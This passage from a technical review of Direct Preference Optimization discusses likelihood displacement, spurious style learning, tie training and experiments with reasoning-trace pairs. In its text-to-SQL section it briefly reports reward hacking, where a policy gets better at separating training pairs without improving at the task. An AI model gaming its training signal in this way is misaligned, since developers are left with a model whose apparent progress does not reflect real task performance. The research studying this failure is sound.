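| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

The margin grows in every row. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected gradient was often larger than the chosen one, which leads to the outcome in the middle row. When they trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with DPO on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected summaries tended to fall.

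### Pairs that differ only in wording

Two correct ticket traces might match word for word, except that the chosen one says "So the answer is £39.60" and the rejected one says "Thus the answer is £39.60". The words before the split cancel out in the loss. At the split, training raises the probability of "So" relative to "Thus". After the split, both traces contain the same words in almost the same context, and the probability of those words in the chosen trace tends to fall.

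Suppose "answer" has a probability of 0.9 after "So" in the chosen trace and 0.7 after "Thus" in the rejected one. The push on the word's score equals one minus its probability, upward by 0.1 from the chosen trace and downward by 0.3 from the rejected one. If the network treats the two contexts nearly alike, the net push of −0.2 lowers the word's probability in both. Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model, assuming that each shared word is at least as likely in the chosen context as in the rejected one. Every shared word after the split then becomes less likely, so a longer shared ending means a larger total drop.

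A test of the prediction used GPT-2 small and a sentiment task. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the log-probability of the chosen response rose. It fell when both responses continued with the word "sentiment", and fell further when they ended with "sentiment based on my judgement".

The two 2024 papers disagree about one-word answers. Training on them worked well for Yuan and colleagues but badly for Razin and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues' theorem for this case assumes that the hidden embeddings are frozen and only the final layer is trained, which rules out the shift that moved "No" towards "Yes". The papers also differ on what makes two responses similar. On UltraFeedback, the edit distance between the two responses did not predict displacement, but CHES did. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups attribute the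 problem to similar pairs but measure similarity differently. Counting shared words is therefore a poor way to predict displacement for a pair of long traces. Two paraphrases of one argument share few words but might well have similar embeddings, and neither 2024 paper includes training on such pairs.

Displacement doesn't necessarily hurt reasoning, because many traces lead to £39.60 and the lost probability could go to another correct wording. But at a decisive step, such as choosing what to subtract from 44, only a few continuations are right. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to lower performance on maths and reasoning.

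### Labels that never disagree

A margin of 2 at a beta of 0.1 requires a log-ratio difference of 20. If the choice between "So" and "Thus" has to supply all of that difference, the odds of "So" over "Thus" must rise by a factor of nearly 500 million, even though "So" is only slightly better. The preference label doesn't record how much better it is.

Repeated labels could keep the best margin finite if some of them disagree. Suppose 100 people compare two traces and 73 prefer the first. The total loss is then lowest at a margin of about 1, because a larger margin would raise the loss on the 27 dissenting labels by more than it lowered the loss on the other 73. If all 100 people agree, there is no best margin, because a larger one always gives a lower loss. Changing beta doesn't fix this, since an infinite margin requires an infinite difference in log-ratios at any beta. Beta therefore no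 longer limits how far the model moves from the reference model, as it did in the original objective. Unanimous labels are the normal case, because an answer checker gives a pair the same label every time and most preference datasets have only one label per pair.

Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) in 2023, which gives the difference a finite target. Write Δ<sub>w</sub> and Δ<sub>l</sub> for the changes in the two log-probabilities since training began. The loss is

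$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With a beta of 0.1, the target difference is 5, and the loss rises if the difference exceeds it. But IPO still depends only on the difference, so the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses can fall by 10 and 15 and still meet the target exactly. Razin and colleagues saw displacement with both IPO and DPO.

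In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, making four passes through the data. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with those of the starting model. The trained model won 51.8% of the comparisons after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% kept becoming less likely in each of the next three. The beta was only 0.01, which allows the model to move very far from its starting point, so the decline may be slower at ordinary settings.

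They also offer a theoretical reason for the fall. The DPO loss is the same whether the penalty for departing from the reference model covers every possible response or only those in the dataset. If the penalty covers only those in the dataset, and some response outside it has at least as high a reward as those inside, the best policy cuts each dataset response to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its original probability. The reward condition is easy to meet when the dataset holds two responses per prompt.

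### A best response that ends up last

DPO can fail even with unlimited, honest labels and a perfectly minimised loss. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) constructs such a case by violating the assumption in DPO's derivation that the policy can represent any distribution.

Three responses, A, B and C, have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number, θ:

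$$\pi(A) = \frac{e^{\theta}}{Z}, \qquad \pi(B) = \frac{e^{-\theta}}{Z}, \qquad \pi(C) = \frac{1}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta} + 1$$

At the start, θ is zero and each response has a probability of one third. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and no setting raises both. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. Labellers prefer A 73% of the time, as a reward difference of 1 implies. The implicit rewards of A and C differ by β × θ, so DPO fits these labels by setting θ to about 1/β. With β = 10, θ is 0.1 and the policy gives A 36.7%, C 33.2% and B 30.1%. B, the best response, is now the least likely, and the average reward has dropped from 1 to 0.97.

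If most of the comparisons had been between A and B, DPO would have set θ to about −0.05 and ranked B first. The labels are equally truthful in the two datasets, and only the pair counts differ. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ in both cases, because it raises the average reward directly. (The general analysis holds for large values of beta, but in this example θ comes out positive at any beta when A–C pairs dominate.)

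A language model has billions of parameters, but there are vastly more possible traces, so it too can't set every trace's probability independently. If a dataset consists mostly of terse correct traces chosen over terse wrong ones, training on those pairs could also shift the probabilities of exploratory traces, in a direction that no labeller picked.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen trace, also called a negative log-likelihood term. Pang and colleagues used it in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024). In its plainest form, the loss is

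$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

where λ sets the strength of the extra term. The term strengthens the push along g<sub>w</sub> and leaves the push along g<sub>l</sub> alone. Take the middle row of the gradient table, where both traces fell. With a beta of 0.1, DPO's coefficient at the start of training is 0.05. Setting λ to 0.02 multiplies the chosen gradient by 1.4, and the changes become +0.6 and −2. Setting it to 0.05 doubles the chosen gradient, and the changes become +3 and +1, so the rejected trace rises too.

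The evidence that the term helps is fairly good. It prevented the fall in refusals in experiments by Razin and colleagues. *ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that it turned a loss of accuracy into a small gain on reasoning pairs with short chosen traces. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports little fall in chosen likelihood with a similar term, but it has no comparison run without the term.

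The drawback of the extra term is its effect on style. DPO's coefficient shrinks as the margin grows, while the extra term's coefficient, λ, stays fixed. At a margin of 2, DPO's coefficient has dropped to 0.012, so a λ of 0.02 already outweighs it. From then on, the model mostly learns to imitate the chosen trace, including any padding or mannerisms that both traces share and that DPO alone would have left roughly unchanged.

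DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen trace falls below its starting probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \lambda \max(0, -\Delta_w)\big]\Big)$$

In the example that opened this section, where the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected traces changed by −10 and −30, a λ of 5 lowers the margin from 2 to −3 and raises the loss from 0.13 to 3.05. Yuan and colleagues saw chosen log-probabilities rise under DPOP. However, once the chosen trace's log-probability is back above its starting value, the loss is ordinary DPO again and the margin can still grow without limit. The developer also has to choose a value for λ.

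Gopalan and colleagues compared several of these losses on Llama 3.1 8B, along with their own method, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number for each response in the data. These numbers are constrained to account for the part of the reward that the policy can't represent. The scores are accuracies on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, on which the starting model scored 25.37%.

| Loss | Trained on general chat preferences | Trained on MMLU-Pro answers |
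|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.06% | 46.60% |
| IPO | 31.73% | 47.17% |
| DPOP | 32.64% | 48.25% |
| AuxDPO | 39.26% | 51.95% |

Training with DPO on chat preferences produced a small overall gain, but accuracy fell in some subjects, such as history, where it dropped from 38.06% to 32.55%. How DPO compares with other loss functions isn't consistent, though. When two smaller models were trained on RewardBench 2, a set of preference pairs, DPO improved their ranking of held-out pairs more than IPO or DPOP did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* also cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for multiple testing.

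Pipano and colleagues propose a loss called SquaredPO, which divides beta by the ratio of a response's current probability to its original one, so the penalty grows as a chosen response becomes less likely. With this loss, the win rate stayed between 50.6% and 51.0% through four passes over the data, hardly an improvement on the starting model. Stopping DPO after one pass did about as well without a new loss. But early stopping requires saving checkpoints and testing each one, and the best checkpoint may come before the model has learned the contrast the developer wanted.

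Developers can also filter the training data. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which raised refusal rates more than the log-likelihood term did. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell when they kept more. The filter tends to discard pairs whose outcomes match, so a developer using such pairs to teach a style of reasoning would lose much of the relevant data.

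### What to log during training

The loss and the margin don't show displacement, so training logs should record the changes in the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately. Averages per token make traces of different lengths comparable. The distribution matters as well as the average, because the log-probabilities of a few chosen traces may fall sharply while most hardly change. Pipano and colleagues plotted a histogram of the changes after each pass for this reason.

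A modest fall in the chosen log-probability isn't alarming by itself. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the change in log-probability is the negative of a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. Any training that alters the model therefore makes its old responses less likely on average. But chosen responses aren't a random sample of the old ones, and those with low CHES scores became more likely. An argument recounted in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* therefore goes too far in concluding from the average that DPO inevitably lowers the chosen response's likelihood.

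To see where the probability went, developers can track a few responses that are in no training pair, such as a reworded version of the correct ticket trace and a trace that ends in the wrong answer, £40. The displacement is probably benign if the reworded trace gains probability while the chosen trace loses it, but not if the trace ending in £40 gains.

None of these numbers replaces testing what the model writes. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, show that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate, the share of comparisons in which a labeller prefers the model's response to a competitor's. They recommend selecting checkpoints by win rate. For maths, the accuracy of freshly generated answers serves the same purpose and takes less work to measure. Recording the length of the traces as well shows whether accuracy and length changed together.

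## Theory and tests of how DPO learns surface features

Suppose a developer labels traces as chosen or rejected by whether their final answers are correct, and the correct traces happen to contain more bullet points. Training on these pairs may make the model more accurate, more likely to use bullet points, or both. The bullet points are a spurious feature because they predict which trace is chosen without making it better. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) derives how much weight DPO gives to such a feature and tests a way to reduce that weight.

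### Two features and two equations

The analysis describes each response by a list of numbers, φ, called its features. Causal features determine how good the response is, and all the others are spurious. The policy is log-linear:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto e^{\theta \cdot \varphi(x,y)}$$

Each feature has one weight in θ, and training changes only the weights. Δφ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, and θ̃ is the change in the weights since training began. The margin is then β θ̃ · Δφ, and DPO becomes a logistic regression on feature differences.

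Before training, all the margins are zero and every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5. The average gradient is therefore

$$\nabla L = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\varphi]$$

The first training step moves each feature's weight in proportion to the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected traces. If chosen traces average 0.5 higher on quality and 0.4 higher on some style, the style's weight moves 80% as far as quality's.

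The pushes weaken as the margins grow. For small margins, the gradient weight σ(−m) is about 1/2 − m/4, and the average gradient reaches zero when

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\varphi\,\Delta\varphi^{\top}]$$

The diagonal of Σ contains the average squared difference in each feature. The other entries are cross-moments, the average products of the differences in two features. Suppose quality and style both have an average squared difference of 1 and their cross-moment is 0.2. Measuring the weights in units of 2/β gives two equations:

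$$w_q + 0.2\,w_s = 0.5, \qquad 0.2\,w_q + w_s = 0.4$$

The solution is 0.4375 for quality and 0.3125 for style, so the trained policy relies on style 71% as much as on quality.

### Mean bias and leakage

Style can gain weight through two channels. Solving the equations for any cross-moment c shows both:

$$w_s = \frac{\mu_s - c\,\mu_q}{1 - c^2}$$

The first channel is mean bias, where chosen traces have more of the style on average than rejected ones. If the cross-moment c is zero, the style weight is 0.4. The second is correlation leakage, where the quality signal affects the style weight through c. If the average style difference is zero but c is still 0.2, the weights are 0.52 for quality and −0.10 for style, so the policy learns to avoid a style that is equally common in chosen and rejected traces.

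The negative sign follows from the approximation. For small margins, the DPO loss is approximately (m − 2)²/8 plus a constant, so training fits every margin to 2 by least squares. Pairs with a large quality gap also tend to have a large style gap, so a negative style weight makes the margins more even. In the original example, the two channels work against each other, which is why the style weight is 0.3125 rather than 0.4.

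Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero when either channel is open, but there are exceptions. If the average style difference were 0.1, the numerator would be 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0, and style would get no weight. This happens when style is correlated with quality but doesn't help predict the label once quality is known. With the exact loss, unlimited data and enough training, the best style weight is also zero if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and depend only on quality, and the policy's features fully capture that quality.

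Real training can easily fail to meet these conditions. Labellers may like the style for its own sake. The model may judge quality poorly, so an easily recognised style gives it information it lacks. Training may also stop too early. When Moya and colleagues simulated labels that depended only on causal features, the weight on the spurious features first rose too high and then drifted down.

If the quality difference is zero in every pair, as when both traces are correct and equally sound, the first equation disappears and the second gives a style weight of 0.4. The data don't change the quality weight, so the model can learn only style. That may be what the developer wants. If the aim is to make the model check its steps, the same equations apply, with checking in place of quality and the phrases that tend to accompany checking in place of style. Training on the pairs can then teach the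 model both the checking and the phrases, or only the phrases.

### Why more pairs don't help

The solution depends only on μ and Σ, which are averages over the source of the pairs. A larger sample gives more precise estimates of these averages but doesn't change them. Moya and colleagues therefore split the loss of performance after deployment into an estimation error, which shrinks with more data, and a shift error, which doesn't. The shift error hurts performance only if the relation between style and quality changes. For example, relying on bullet points does no harm as long as they keep accompanying correct answers.

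One simulation used training sets of 200 to 50,000 pairs, with five causal and five spurious features. With more data, accuracy rose slightly on pairs like those in training, but it levelled off just below chance on pairs where the relation between the spurious features and quality was reversed.

The mathematics makes two strong assumptions: that training only reweights fixed features, and that the margins stay small. A real network can also change how it represents features, and the margins in the two-feature example are already large enough to make the approximation inaccurate. Suppose every difference is either +1 or −1, the chosen trace has the higher quality in 75% of pairs, and it has more of the style in 70%, independently of quality. These pairs have exactly the averages used above. Under the approximation, quality adds 0.875 to the margin and style adds 0.625, but minimising the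 exact loss gives 1.10 and 0.85. The approximation gets the signs and the order right but understates both effects.

Moya and colleagues also tracked the largest margin during training in three simulated settings. It stayed below 1 in only one, and in the other two the simple formula no longer predicted the size of the spurious weights.

### Tests on a neural network and on hotel choices

The next test dropped the log-linear assumption. A small neural network received causal and spurious features mixed together by a random nonlinear function, so neither kind was directly available to it. After training on ordinary preference pairs, it was about 70 percentage points more accurate on pairs where the spurious features agreed with quality than on pairs where they conflicted. With the correlation reversed, its accuracy was about 25%, and increasing the number of training pairs from 2,000 to 128,000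 did not raise it above that level. However, the data made relying on spurious features unusually effective, because the causal features measured quality with a noise level of 1.0, while one spurious feature had a noise level of only 0.15.

The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each prompt described two hotels and asked which one suited the user better. The right choice depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. The descriptions also included irrelevant details, such as the street number, the size of the lobby and the age of the building. In the 5,000 training pairs, the better hotel almost always had the more impressive irrelevant details. The first row below shows how the model did after ordinary DPO. The other rows show how it did when 30% of the training data were ties, which are pairs of nearly equal hotels with random labels.

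| Training data | Details follow quality | Details random | Details reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Plus ties with sharply different details | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| Plus ties with details that follow quality | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

After ordinary DPO the model still did better than chance with the details reversed, so it had learned something about hotels as well as lobbies. But the irrelevant details were in the prompt, and the responses only recommended one hotel or the other. The experiment therefore shows that DPO can teach a model to use the wrong evidence, but not how a mannerism spreads from chosen traces into the model's own writing.

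### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues call their remedy tie training. A developer collects pairs of equally good responses that differ in their spurious features, randomly labels one response in each pair as chosen, and mixes the pairs into the training data without changing the loss function.

Random labels on ties have no average effect at the start of training, because the pushes in the two directions cancel. They take effect once the policy starts to favour one of the styles. Suppose the policy gives one response in a tie a margin of 1 over the other. The gradient weight is 0.73 if the label disagrees with that preference and 0.27 if it agrees, so on average training pushes the margin back towards zero. Only the style weights move, because the two responses are equal in quality.

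In the two-feature example, if ties make up 30% of the data and each has a style difference of +1 or −1, the style weight falls from 0.31 to 0.22 and the quality weight rises from 0.44 to 0.46. If the ties instead have an average squared style difference of 5, the style weight falls to 0.10. Ties with larger style differences therefore reduce the style weight more, in line with the hotel results. The style weight doesn't reach zero, because the ordinary pairs still push it up.

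The last row of the hotel table is a control with the same amount of extra data as the row above, so contrasting details account for the difference between 76.9% and 86.7% accuracy when the details are reversed. The other ties still raised accuracy by nearly 13 points over ordinary pairs, so randomly labeled ties seem to help even without contrasting details. A small share of ties may be enough. In a separate set of runs, making ties 10% of the data improved accuracy on reversed pairs by 11.4 points, and raising the share to 50% brought the total gain to 22.3 points.

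The ties don't have to be exact, but someone still has to find or build them. A developer could ask a language model to rewrite a correct trace in another tone, although a careless rewrite might break a step. Randomly labelled ties didn't prevent likelihood displacement in the refusal experiments by Razin and colleagues. The log-linear theory can't capture that failure because it keeps the features fixed, so anyone adding ties to reasoning traces should still watch for it.

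### Choosing which ties to use

Ties have no effect on training when the model already favors neither response. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a model on the ordinary pairs first, then using it to pick the most useful ties from a pool. The developer then trains a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

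The full version of the method estimates each tie's influence, meaning how much adding it would reduce the policy's reliance on spurious features. For a log-linear policy, the influence of tie j is

$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m_j}{2}\Big)\,a_j$$

N is the number of ordinary pairs, m<sub>j</sub> is the margin between the two tied responses, and a<sub>j</sub> measures whether the resulting push counteracts the policy's current bias once the other weights have adjusted. A tie with a negative influence would worsen the bias. In log-linear simulations, the formula correctly predicted the direction of the change for 99.8% of ties.

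Calculating a<sub>j</sub> for a language model takes a lot of compute. The version that needs less compute ignores a<sub>j</sub> and picks the ties with the largest absolute margins, which requires only the log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and the reference model. If the style differences in the pool follow a suitable Gaussian distribution, no other rule that uses only margins does better on average.

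The rule that needed less computation worked about as well as the one that needed more. With 500 ties selected by this rule, accuracy on hotel pairs with reversed details was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. A second task used pairs from a safety dataset in which the safe response was always the chosen one. The responses had emojis added to them, usually more in the safe one during training and fewer in the safe one during the test. Accuracy on the test pairs was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

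Selection by margin has a weakness when the ties are imperfect. If a rewrite has damaged one response in a pair, a good policy should give that pair a large margin. The rule would then select that pair, and the random label would teach the policy to ignore a real difference. The hotel and emoji tasks avoid most of this risk because a program makes the changes.

### Inverting the pairs that differ only in style

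*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) starts from pairs in which the chosen response is a prepared answer and the rejected response is the model's own attempt. The model's attempt is often factually correct too, which makes the pair an accidental tie that differs only in style. Ordinary DPO then penalizes a correct answer for being worded differently.

Their method asks a judge model whether the rejected answer is factually correct. If it is wrong, training proceeds as usual. If it is right, the method swaps the labels and multiplies the pair's loss by

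$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is the share of pairs with a real factual difference. Yamamoto and Kawahara illustrate this with two factual pairs and three style-only pairs. Each pair has one unit of style difference, and each factual pair also has one unit of factual difference. Ordinary DPO adds up five units of style and two of fact. With the labels of the style-only pairs swapped, p is 0.4 and w is 2/3, so the style total is 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0 while the factual total is still 2.

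Discarding the style-only pairs would not produce this cancellation, because the two factual pairs would still contribute two units of style. However, the cancellation requires the style difference to be the same in every pair, and it holds only for the average gradient at the start of training. It also doesn't remove correlation leakage. Tie training doesn't need a uniform style difference, but it can only shrink the mean bias, not cancel it.

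For reasoning traces, the same idea would mean balancing pairs in which a correct exploratory trace is chosen over a wrong terse one with pairs in which a correct terse trace is chosen over a correct exploratory one. Yamamoto and Kawahara tested the method on factual questions, not long traces. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on text generated from 265 articles, then tested whether it could answer multiple-choice questions about the articles from memory. About two thirds of the preference pairs differed only in style.

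Accuracy was 56.2% before preference training. At the same learning rate, ordinary DPO peaked at 56.0% and the new method at 59.2%. Removing the style-only pairs left ordinary DPO close to the starting accuracy. However, the new method's average accuracy over three runs with different random seeds fell from 58.6% halfway through the data to 56.8% at the end.

A second benchmark covered facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for in a given year. Ordinary DPO lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%, and the new method raised it to 98.2%. Each method was run only once. The pattern was the same for two other base models, though the gains were smaller on one and larger on the other.

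Preference training also changed how the model answered. On the multiple-choice questions, its responses averaged 28 words before preference training and 15 after ordinary DPO, when they were mostly bare answers. Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute this to the rejected responses being longer than the chosen ones, so that making them less likely also made the model less likely to give reasons. With the new method, the style signals cancelled on the first step, but the model's style still changed substantially. Its responses averaged 200 words at the best checkpoint, and it usually recalled parts of the story before answering. By the end of training, the average was 382 words, and 14% of responses ran to the length limit, often repeating one sentence.

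### Comparing DPO with other training methods

Other training methods can pick up accidental patterns too. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted such patterns in 10% or 90% of the training examples and compared SFT, DPO and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains on single responses labeled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs. They used Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models, first with the pattern in 10% of the examples and then in 90%.

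| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct solutions contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: correct answers all lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions on a document: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions on a document: the chosen answer is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

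DPO's accuracy hardly changes in any row. SFT's accuracy collapses in the last row, as expected, because SFT copies its examples and nearly all of them decline to answer. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the preference methods are often better for maths and SFT for questions about documents. But most of those gaps already exist at 10%, so the planted patterns probably didn't cause them.

DPO's stability is also weak evidence that it ignores surface features. The SFT runs used a learning rate nearly seven times as high and made three passes through the data, compared with one for DPO, so DPO may have changed the models less. The maths words are so common that most solutions would contain them anyway. Accuracy scores also wouldn't reveal a harmless mannerism, because a model that had learned to put a date in every answer could score as well as before if the rest of the answer was right.

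### Format bias

Models can easily recognise and produce bullet points, headings, bold type and emojis, so these are natural candidates for spurious features. Moya and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025) on models that overuse numbered lists and similar markers after preference training. Yamamoto and Kawahara cite Ferrao and colleagues (2025), who found that preference tuning amplified style features more than content features.

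The RM-Bench results described earlier concern reward models. The emoji experiment is a closer test of DPO itself, because the label always depended on safety and the researchers controlled the number of emojis. Even with 500 well-chosen ties, the model misranked nearly a third of the reversed pairs, though some of those errors may come from the difficulty of judging safety. The score measures which response the model ranks higher, not how many emojis it would use in its own answers.

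Plain-text reasoning also has formats, such as numbered steps, a restatement of the problem, and a closing line that begins "Let me check". These can be more common in chosen traces than in rejected ones, and a filter that removes Markdown would leave them in place.

### A test that crosses style with correctness

A developer can find out what a set of pairs has taught a model by testing it on problems where style and correctness conflict. Moya and colleagues did this with their small neural network, comparing its accuracy on pairs where the two agree with its accuracy on pairs where they conflict. The four ticket traces show how to adapt the test to reasoning.

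Suppose a developer has used DPO to train a model on pairs in which a correct exploratory trace is usually chosen over a wrong terse one. For each of several hundred new problems, the developer writes four traces, one for each combination of correct or wrong and terse or exploratory, and computes their implicit rewards. Every trace has an implicit reward of zero before DPO, so any differences come from DPO rather than the model's earlier tendencies. The table shows the expected margins for three idealised models. The third uses the approximate effects from the two-feature example, 0.875 for quality and 0.625 for style.

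| Test pair (first trace minus second) | Learned only correctness | Learned only style | Learned both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct exploratory, wrong terse | positive | positive | 1.5 |
| Correct terse, wrong exploratory | positive | negative | 0.25 |
| Correct exploratory, correct terse | zero | positive | 0.625 |
| Correct exploratory, wrong exploratory | positive | zero | 0.875 |

The first row resembles the training data and doesn't distinguish the three models. In the second row, style and correctness conflict, and the model that learned only style ranks the wrong trace higher. The third model ranks the traces correctly in both rows, so counting correct rankings alone would not detect its reliance on style. That reliance shows in its margin, which drops from 1.5 to 0.25 when the preferred style moves from the correct trace to the wrong one. Half the difference between the two margins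 is the effect of style, 0.625, and half their sum is the effect of correctness, 0.875.

The developer should also compare the exploratory trace with the terse one separately for correct and wrong answers. If training has increased the model's preference for the exploratory trace equally in both cases, the model has probably learned the style itself. If the preference has increased only for correct answers, the model may have learned to value checks that find mistakes over checks that repeat them. Adding a style effect to a correctness effect wouldn't describe this second case, and averaging over all the pairs would hide it.

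Length can distort comparisons between terse and exploratory traces, so it helps to include a few versions padded or trimmed to equal length. The wrong traces should contain the same mistake in both styles, and someone needs to check that the rewriting hasn't introduced new mistakes. Testing on a third style that never appears in the training pairs shows whether the correctness effect extends beyond the two styles used in training.

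The crossed test can also compare training sets. A developer could train one copy of the model on correct exploratory traces chosen over wrong terse ones, and another on correct terse traces chosen over wrong exploratory ones. If both copies become more accurate, and the first writes longer, more hesitant traces while the second writes shorter ones, they have learned both correctness and style from the pairs. If only the style changes, the correctness labels have had little effect.

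## Experiments that vary correctness and the models that wrote the traces

Developers who use DPO to improve reasoning usually choose a correct trace and reject an incorrect one. The source of the incorrect trace determines how else it differs from the correct one.

### Right steps over wrong steps

In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) compared two sources of wrong reasoning. They split the worked solutions to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems into steps. Each step became the chosen response to a prompt containing the problem and the steps before it. For the rejected response, they either replaced the digits in the step with random ones or asked a smaller model to write the next step.

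In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The chosen first step is "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May". Replacing the digits gives "Natalia sold 32/4 = 19 clips in May", which has the same wording but the wrong numbers. Llama-2-7B-chat's step repeats the April figure and then correctly gives 24 for May. Rejecting that step teaches the model being trained only about wording, not arithmetic. Because weak models often write valid steps, Lahlou and colleagues also randomised the digits in those steps before training on them.

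The table shows Falcon2-11B's accuracy on GSM8K, AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) and ARC (multiple-choice science). The DPO runs started from the SFT model.

| Training | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.66% | 31.50% | 76.11% |
| SFT on the correct steps | 55.43% | 30.71% | 75.60% |
| DPO, correct steps with digits replaced as rejected | 58.91% | 35.04% | 76.02% |
| DPO, Llama-7B steps with digits replaced as rejected | 56.10% | 30.71% | 77.05% |
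| DPO, Gemma-2B steps with digits replaced as rejected | 53.68% | 29.92% | 75.94% |

The pairs with identical wording worked best on maths. Falcon solved 46 more of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems after training on them than after SFT, while pairs that added another model's wording produced much smaller gains or lowered the score. This suggests that matching the style of the two responses helps the model learn from the error. But the errors are odd. One rejected step reads "25+98 = 12", a mistake that few models would make, so Falcon may have learned mainly to copy numbers correctly from the problem. Its improvement on AQuA suggests that it learned something broader, but the gain was only 11 questions out of 254.

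Another test by Lahlou and colleagues bears on the earlier theory of shared endings, which predicts that DPO can lower the probability of text that both responses contain. When they kept the correct later steps after the corrupted one, so that both responses ended in the same words, GSM8K accuracy fell from 58.30% to 57.01%. The drop fits the prediction but is small. The setup that scored 58.30% also appears to be the same one that scored 58.91% in the main results, so differences of half a point mean little here.

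*Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* studies the effect of adding reasoning to DPO pairs for text-to-SQL, the task of turning an ordinary question into a database query. Datasets for this task usually contain only the final queries, and DPO on such data often failed to improve accuracy or lowered it. When the researchers added synthetic reasoning to the responses, DPO consistently improved accuracy. They attribute this partly to less reward hacking, where the policy gets better at separating the training pairs without getting better at the task.

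One possible reason is that a right query and a wrong one may differ only in a column name, which provides little training signal beyond that name. A trace also includes the reasons for choosing one column over the other. But the comparison is between reasoning and no reasoning, so it can't show which part of the trace helped.

### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a pair can improve a model even when the chosen response is no better than what the model already writes, provided it is better than the rejected one. Under this hypothesis, the model learns from the difference in quality between the two responses, called the delta. SFT on the same chosen response would leave the model unchanged or make it worse.

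In the simplest test, quality is the number of bold section headings in a response. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per response, more than any response in the DPO pairs had.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

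SFT moved the model towards using three headings. DPO trained it to use more, and it ended up making nearly every word a heading. The labels always favor more headings, so nothing in the DPO loss limits the policy to three. A small, consistent difference in style can therefore produce a habit far more extreme than any example in the data.

The main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model ready for preference training. The original Tülu 3 recipe collected responses to 271,000 prompts from many strong models and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from a smaller model in the same family, without scoring any of them. The averages below cover 11 benchmarks.

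| Preference data | Average | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 81.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 | 36.1 |
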